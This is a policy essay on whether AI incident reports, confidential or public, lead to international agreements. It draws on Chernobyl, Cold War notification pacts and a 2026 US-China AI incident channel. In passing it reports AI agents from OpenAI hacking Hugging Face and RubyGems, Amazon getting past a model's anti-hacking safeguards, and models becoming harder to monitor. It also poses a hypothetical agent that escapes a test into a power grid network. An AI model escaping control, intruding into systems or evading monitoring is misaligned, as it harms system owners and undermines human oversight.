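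The OECD's monitor and WHO's software both scan the news, but WHO can also ask a government for an answer within 24 hours. That power might have been useful in 2026, when outsiders were the first to reveal several of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. It would work only if the international body knew whom to ask. WHO contacts the country where an outbreak is happening, but an AI incident may involve a developer in one country, servers in another and victims in a third. Nobody publicly connected the activity on RubyGems to OpenAI for four months. An AI treaty would have to specify which government must answer, and probably require developers to make their agents traceable so that the government could answer.

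Governments might also hesitate to report AI incidents for the same reason they hesitate to report animal disease. A notice about a leading American or Chinese model could prompt other countries to ban it, at great cost to the company and its home country. WOAH's approach suggests that agreeing in advance on proportionate responses could partly solve this problem. For example, countries could restrict only the affected version of a model and lift the restriction once independent tests showed that the developer had fixed the problem.

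## Could a confidentially reported AI incident lead to international action?

A confidential report could help bring about a narrow agreement, such as a promise between governments to warn each other about accidents, if it reaches officials already willing to negotiate. It is unlikely to lead to a broad treaty. Rival governments made similar narrow agreements during the Cold War with little public pressure, although the public knew about some of the accidents that worried those governments. None of the international steps on AI in 2026 is known to have started with a confidential incident report.

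### Why public events change policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how problems reach the top of the American government's agenda. He found that three processes run more or less separately: officials notice problems, specialists work out possible solutions, and the political mood changes, for example after an election. A *policy window* is a short period when advocates can bring the three together and get a solution adopted. A disaster can open a window, but the window may close before anyone has a workable proposal.

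In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. They mainly affect a particular place or group, and either do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. Birkland compared how Congress responded to different kinds of disaster and found that much depended on whether organised groups were ready to use the disaster to press for new policy. Scientists and engineers did so after earthquakes, while hurricanes had few such advocates.

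When the public learns of an event at the same time as officials, the officials can't decide privately how serious it is or whether to mention it. Journalists ask them what they will do, and groups with a proposal can cite the event to support it. If officials learn of an AI incident from a confidential report, they can file the report and do nothing without anyone outside asking why.

Under Kingdon's theory, a confidential report could still matter. Officials also notice problems through statistics and feedback from the programmes they run, and an incident report could alert them in the same way. But both theories come from American domestic politics, where one government can act alone, while an international agreement requires several governments to want it at the same time.

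### Chernobyl and the accidents before it

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm. Swedish experts found no leak at the plant, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of an accident, but the state news agency published a short announcement that evening, more than two and a half days after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Western governments therefore heard about the disaster at about the same time as their voters.

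The leaders of seven large democracies called for a reporting agreement on 5 May, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an early-warning system on 14 May. Government experts met in Vienna in July and, in less than four weeks, drafted the early-notification convention and another on emergency assistance. The IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

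The experts could work this fast because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same two subjects in 1984 and 1985. In Kingdon's terms, the experts already had a solution ready when the policy window opened.

Earlier nuclear accidents show what can happen when only officials know about an accident. In September 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret Soviet site in the Urals, contaminating a large area and forcing more than 10,000 people to leave their homes. The CIA had learned of an accident there by about 1960 but kept quiet, and the public in the West heard little about it until the exiled Soviet scientist Zhores Medvedev wrote about it in 1976. No international agreement followed in those years. In 1975, a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's suffered fuel damage near Leningrad, but the Soviet authorities did not pass on the lessons to the staff at Chernobyl.

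This comparison suggests that publicity helps lead to international action, but the two accidents differed in other ways. Chernobyl spread far more radiation across borders than the 1957 explosion, and relations between the superpowers were improving by 1986. Foreign governments might have demanded an agreement even if they had kept the radiation readings secret.

### How often do disasters produce agreements?

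There seems to be no reliable count of how often disasters lead to treaties. Judging by well-known examples would overstate the rate, because people are more likely to remember a disaster that changed the law. The table therefore includes some disasters that led to little legal change.

| Disaster | International result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the *Titanic*, 1912 | Convention on lifeboats, radio and ice patrols, though war kept it from taking effect as planned | 21 months |
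| *Torrey Canyon* oil spill off Britain, 1967 | Conventions on paying for oil damage and on stopping a dangerous ship at sea | 32 months |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Voluntary IAEA guidelines | Five to six years |
| Bhopal chemical leak, 1984 | Labour convention on industrial accidents, which few countries have ratified | Eight and a half years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months |
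| Fukushima, 2011 | Non-binding declaration on reactor safety | 47 months |

Governments agree more readily to warn each other, help each other or settle who pays than to accept rules about what they can do at home. The notification convention requires countries to report accidents at civilian reactors but lets them decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending it to require safety upgrades at older plants, but the United States and others objected, and countries settled for the declaration.

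*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that some AI security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act. The comparison is discouraging for international action, because Three Mile Island changed American regulation much more than it changed international law. The Hugging Face attack did far less damage than any disaster in the table. If it did prompt an agreement, history suggests that the agreement would cover notification, and that limits on what companies may build would come later or not at all.

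### Quiet agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had alarmed people around the world. During the crisis, the Soviet ambassador had to send urgent messages by telegraph. According to Lawfare, he later recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The Lawfare article uses the story to argue for setting up an AI hotline before any comparable crisis. Because public alarm led to the 1963 hotline, two later agreements are better tests of whether officials can act without it.

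On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also agreed to give notice before certain missile tests and if its warning systems detected unidentified objects. They would send urgent messages over the hotline. The agreement came out of closed working groups attached to the talks on limiting nuclear weapons, and no single accident prompted it.

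But the public knew a good deal about the danger. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs, and the US Navy spent weeks searching the sea for one of them. Another bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968. Newspapers covered both accidents, and films such as *Dr. Strangelove* had made accidental nuclear war a familiar idea. Officials knew more of the alarming details. The public knew that a bomber had crashed in North Carolina in 1961, for example, but it was not widely known until 2013 that a government engineer had concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

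The second agreement, signed in May 1972, concerned incidents at sea. American and Soviet warships had been following each other at close range, pointing guns and sometimes colliding. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967, and the press reported the collisions at once. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval officers did much of the negotiating. They agreed that ships should keep clear of each other, avoid simulated attacks and use special signals, and that the two navies would meet every year to discuss problems.

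The annual meetings attracted little press coverage, which let officers discuss incidents frankly without having to defend their country in public. The meetings continued through the tense early 1980s. This is good evidence that confidentiality can help an agreement work, but weaker evidence that secret reports can start one, because the collisions were already public.

In a more recent example involving AI, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces the groundwork to five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Brookings helped run those talks, so it has a reason to stress their importance, but no AI disaster or public campaign obviously explains the timing. The promise also required both countries to give up little,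 since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

In all three cases, the governments could see the danger for themselves. American and Soviet admirals each had reports from their own captains, and both sides operated nuclear weapons that might malfunction. A confidential AI report would often describe something that only one company had seen. That company's government would first have to believe the company and then persuade a rival government.

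### The US-China incident channel

The most concrete international response to AI incidents so far is a US proposal that the United States and China warn each other about them. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). He said he wanted the two leading AI powers to become more transparent with each other. The proposal left out export controls on AI chips, and China had not yet said whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

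China accepted the idea within a week. After President Trump hosted Xi in Washington, both governments announced they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another round of AI talks in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two governments, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

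The details remained unsettled. On 3 October, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still wrote that the United States would propose the system. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described rapid warnings about serious incidents as planned, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a warning or what the recipient should do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

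Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. For now the channel is a political commitment, and no warning is publicly known to have passed through it.

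### What prompted the proposal

The Hugging Face attack can't have prompted the US and China to start talking about AI. Trump and Xi agreed to begin an AI dialogue in Beijing in May, two months before the attack, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. On 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its role in the attack, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials were already planning the September round.

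A more likely early influence is Mythos, the Anthropic model that appeared in April and proved very good at finding security flaws. Kahn and Forlini report that it alarmed American security officials and financial regulators. They were reacting to a public announcement of the model's abilities, not an incident, which shows that governments sometimes respond to a danger before it does much harm.

The attack may still have influenced the content of the talks. The proposal for an *incident* mechanism came two months after the attack, in the same month that outsiders revealed more misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. The timing is consistent with public disclosure having influenced the proposal, but Bessent's public explanation, as Sedensky quotes it, refers to common threats in general. Officials may also have acted on confidential information, but we cannot tell from public sources what influenced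 them.

Chinese commentators argued instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead in AI (Asia Times, 2026). In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) list American accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation, although the experts they consulted saw cybersecurity as a shared weakness.

Trade officials have led the US-China AI talks so far. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultations. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this is practical because the trade teams meet often and have a stable relationship. But trade negotiators don't normally respond to cyberattacks, whereas the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea worked partly because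 the officers who met each year understood ships. Either side might also be tempted to treat a warning as leverage in trade negotiations.

### Europe's hopes for a global agreement

The European Union wants something much broader, a global AI pact. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November *Financial Times* report that Brussels was renewing its push for the pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of an incident that crosses borders and is likely to happen again.

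European officials are hoping for a policy window in Kingdon's sense. They have a public incident to point to and an election result that may weaken President Trump, who opposes global rules. But Trump will still run American foreign policy, and a treaty would need his support as well as two-thirds of the Senate. At the Shenzhen summit, he again rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen acknowledged that working with Congress on this would take time.

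The pact is therefore an aspiration and has no agreed text. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk describes an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament ask EU leaders to support it.

Confidential information could contribute more to international action if the Commission shared it with foreign regulators under Article 78(5) of the AI Act. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could give negotiators a much better idea of the danger than they can get from the press.

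The Commission would first need a confidentiality agreement, and none with the United States or China is publicly known. An agreement with the United States would be easier to reach, because the two sides already share other sensitive information. Arnold and Llerena argue that sharing selected reports among close allies would improve security while adding little regulatory burden, and they suggest the UK's AI Security Institute as another source of expertise. Sharing reports could help allies adopt a common position before they approach China, but it would not by itself bring China into an agreement.

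### Getting a report to the right officials

Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a Chinese power company. The agent damages nothing, and the developer shuts it down two days later. The power company has detected the intrusion and can trace some of the traffic to American servers.

China would probably suspect American intelligence agencies. A quick warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, so a US-China channel should handle cases like this. But the state laws might not require the developer to report the incident, and Cal OES would not have to forward a report to the federal government. Even if Cal OES did forward one, a federal agency would need to recognise the diplomatic risk and tell whoever runs the channel.

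Reports under the 1971 agreement had a much shorter path to the leaders who would use the hotline, because the armed forces owned the weapons and their commanders answered to those leaders. The White House's request that AI developers disclose incidents immediately could shorten the path for AI reports, but it has no clear legal force. A law could instead require state offices to send any report involving a foreign system to a named federal office within hours.

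In the EU, a report has fewer steps to go through at first, because the AI Office is part of the Commission. But member states still control much of foreign and security policy, so an alarming report might need to reach 27 governments before the EU could take a common position.

### Convincing a rival government

In the power-company example, China might not believe the warning, because a spy agency that had been caught would also have reason to call the intrusion an accident. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that one side could misread a technical failure as an attack because the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice or common understanding of how to respond.

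The American government could make its account more believable by including facts that China can check, such as the servers the agent used, the accounts it took over and the exact time the developer shut it down. If the power company's logs matched, China would have some reason to accept that the American government knew what had happened, but the match would not prove the intrusion was accidental. A record of honest warnings about smaller incidents would also help, as would sending the warning before China complained.

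A warning that harms the sender is also easier to believe. The United States would embarrass itself, and perhaps expose an American company to legal claims, by admitting that the company had lost control of its model. If the United States instead warned confidentially that a new model was so dangerous that both countries should slow down, the message would be harder to believe, because a country that feared falling behind might send the same one. The Chinese commentators who doubted Washington's motives would probably see it as an attempt to avoid falling behind.

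In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings with the United States, including talks on safety at sea. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. A channel for AI incidents could also fail when relations are worst, which is when an unexplained intrusion would be most alarming.

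### Sharing a warning without sharing secrets

The details that make a warning believable can be the ones a government least wants to reveal. A full log of the agent's actions might show China how to break into similar systems, or how capable an unreleased American model is. A short statement like the one SB 53 requires would reveal little, but China would have little reason to believe it.

The Cold War agreements show that governments can often share safety information without giving away sensitive technical details. A country could report a nuclear weapon accident without explaining how the weapon worked. American scientists also shared some information with the Soviet Union about ways to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because both countries were safer if neither lost control of its weapons. An AI warning could identify the affected systems and explain how to remove the agent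 without revealing how the developer trained it.

Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he thinks distrust could hinder even these, EconoTimes reports. According to its article *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the two governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. This might be a safer start, because general advice on isolating a test environment is useful even if nobody admits to an accident.

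A company may disclose less in a confidential report if it expects the Chinese government to receive it. The law could reduce this problem by allowing officials to share only a fixed set of facts with foreign governments and, if there is time, by letting the company see the message before officials send it.

### Does public shock produce bad policy?

One argument for confidential reporting is that frightened governments make poor decisions. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight reactors within months and set a date for closing the rest, reversing an extension it had approved the year before. Replacing much of the lost power with fossil fuels increased air pollution, which the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Supporters of the phase-out would reply that Germany had debated leaving nuclear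 power for decades and that the estimate omits some of the policy's benefits. Still, Germans could learn little from the accident in Japan about how much pollution would follow from closing their own reactors.

Public attention also fades. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle*, in which people become alarmed about a problem, discover how expensive it would be to solve and then lose interest. A government that promised an AI treaty in the week of a disaster might be unwilling to pay for inspectors two years later.

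But governments can make hasty policy even without a public disaster. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Kahn and Forlini report that Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone, including its own staff, and that the government lifted the controls two weeks later. The government may have had good reasons to act fast, but the episode gives little support to the idea that officials stay calm when they learn of a danger through technical channels.

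Agreements drafted quickly can last. Experts drafted the 1986 nuclear conventions in a few weeks, and both are still in force 40 years later. Public attention faded long ago, but by then governments had accepted a legal duty and the IAEA had staff to carry it out. A private understanding between leaders is easier to abandon, because a successor can drop it without voters noticing.

The 1986 conventions also suggest how confidential reports could be useful before a public disaster. The IAEA had already written guidelines when Chernobyl made governments want a treaty. Officials who had read several years of AI incident reports could likewise draft rules on which incidents require a warning, what the warning must contain and who receives it. They could test the draft on past incidents and negotiate some of it privately. If a public disaster then made governments want an agreement, they would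 have a better draft than they could write in a few weeks.
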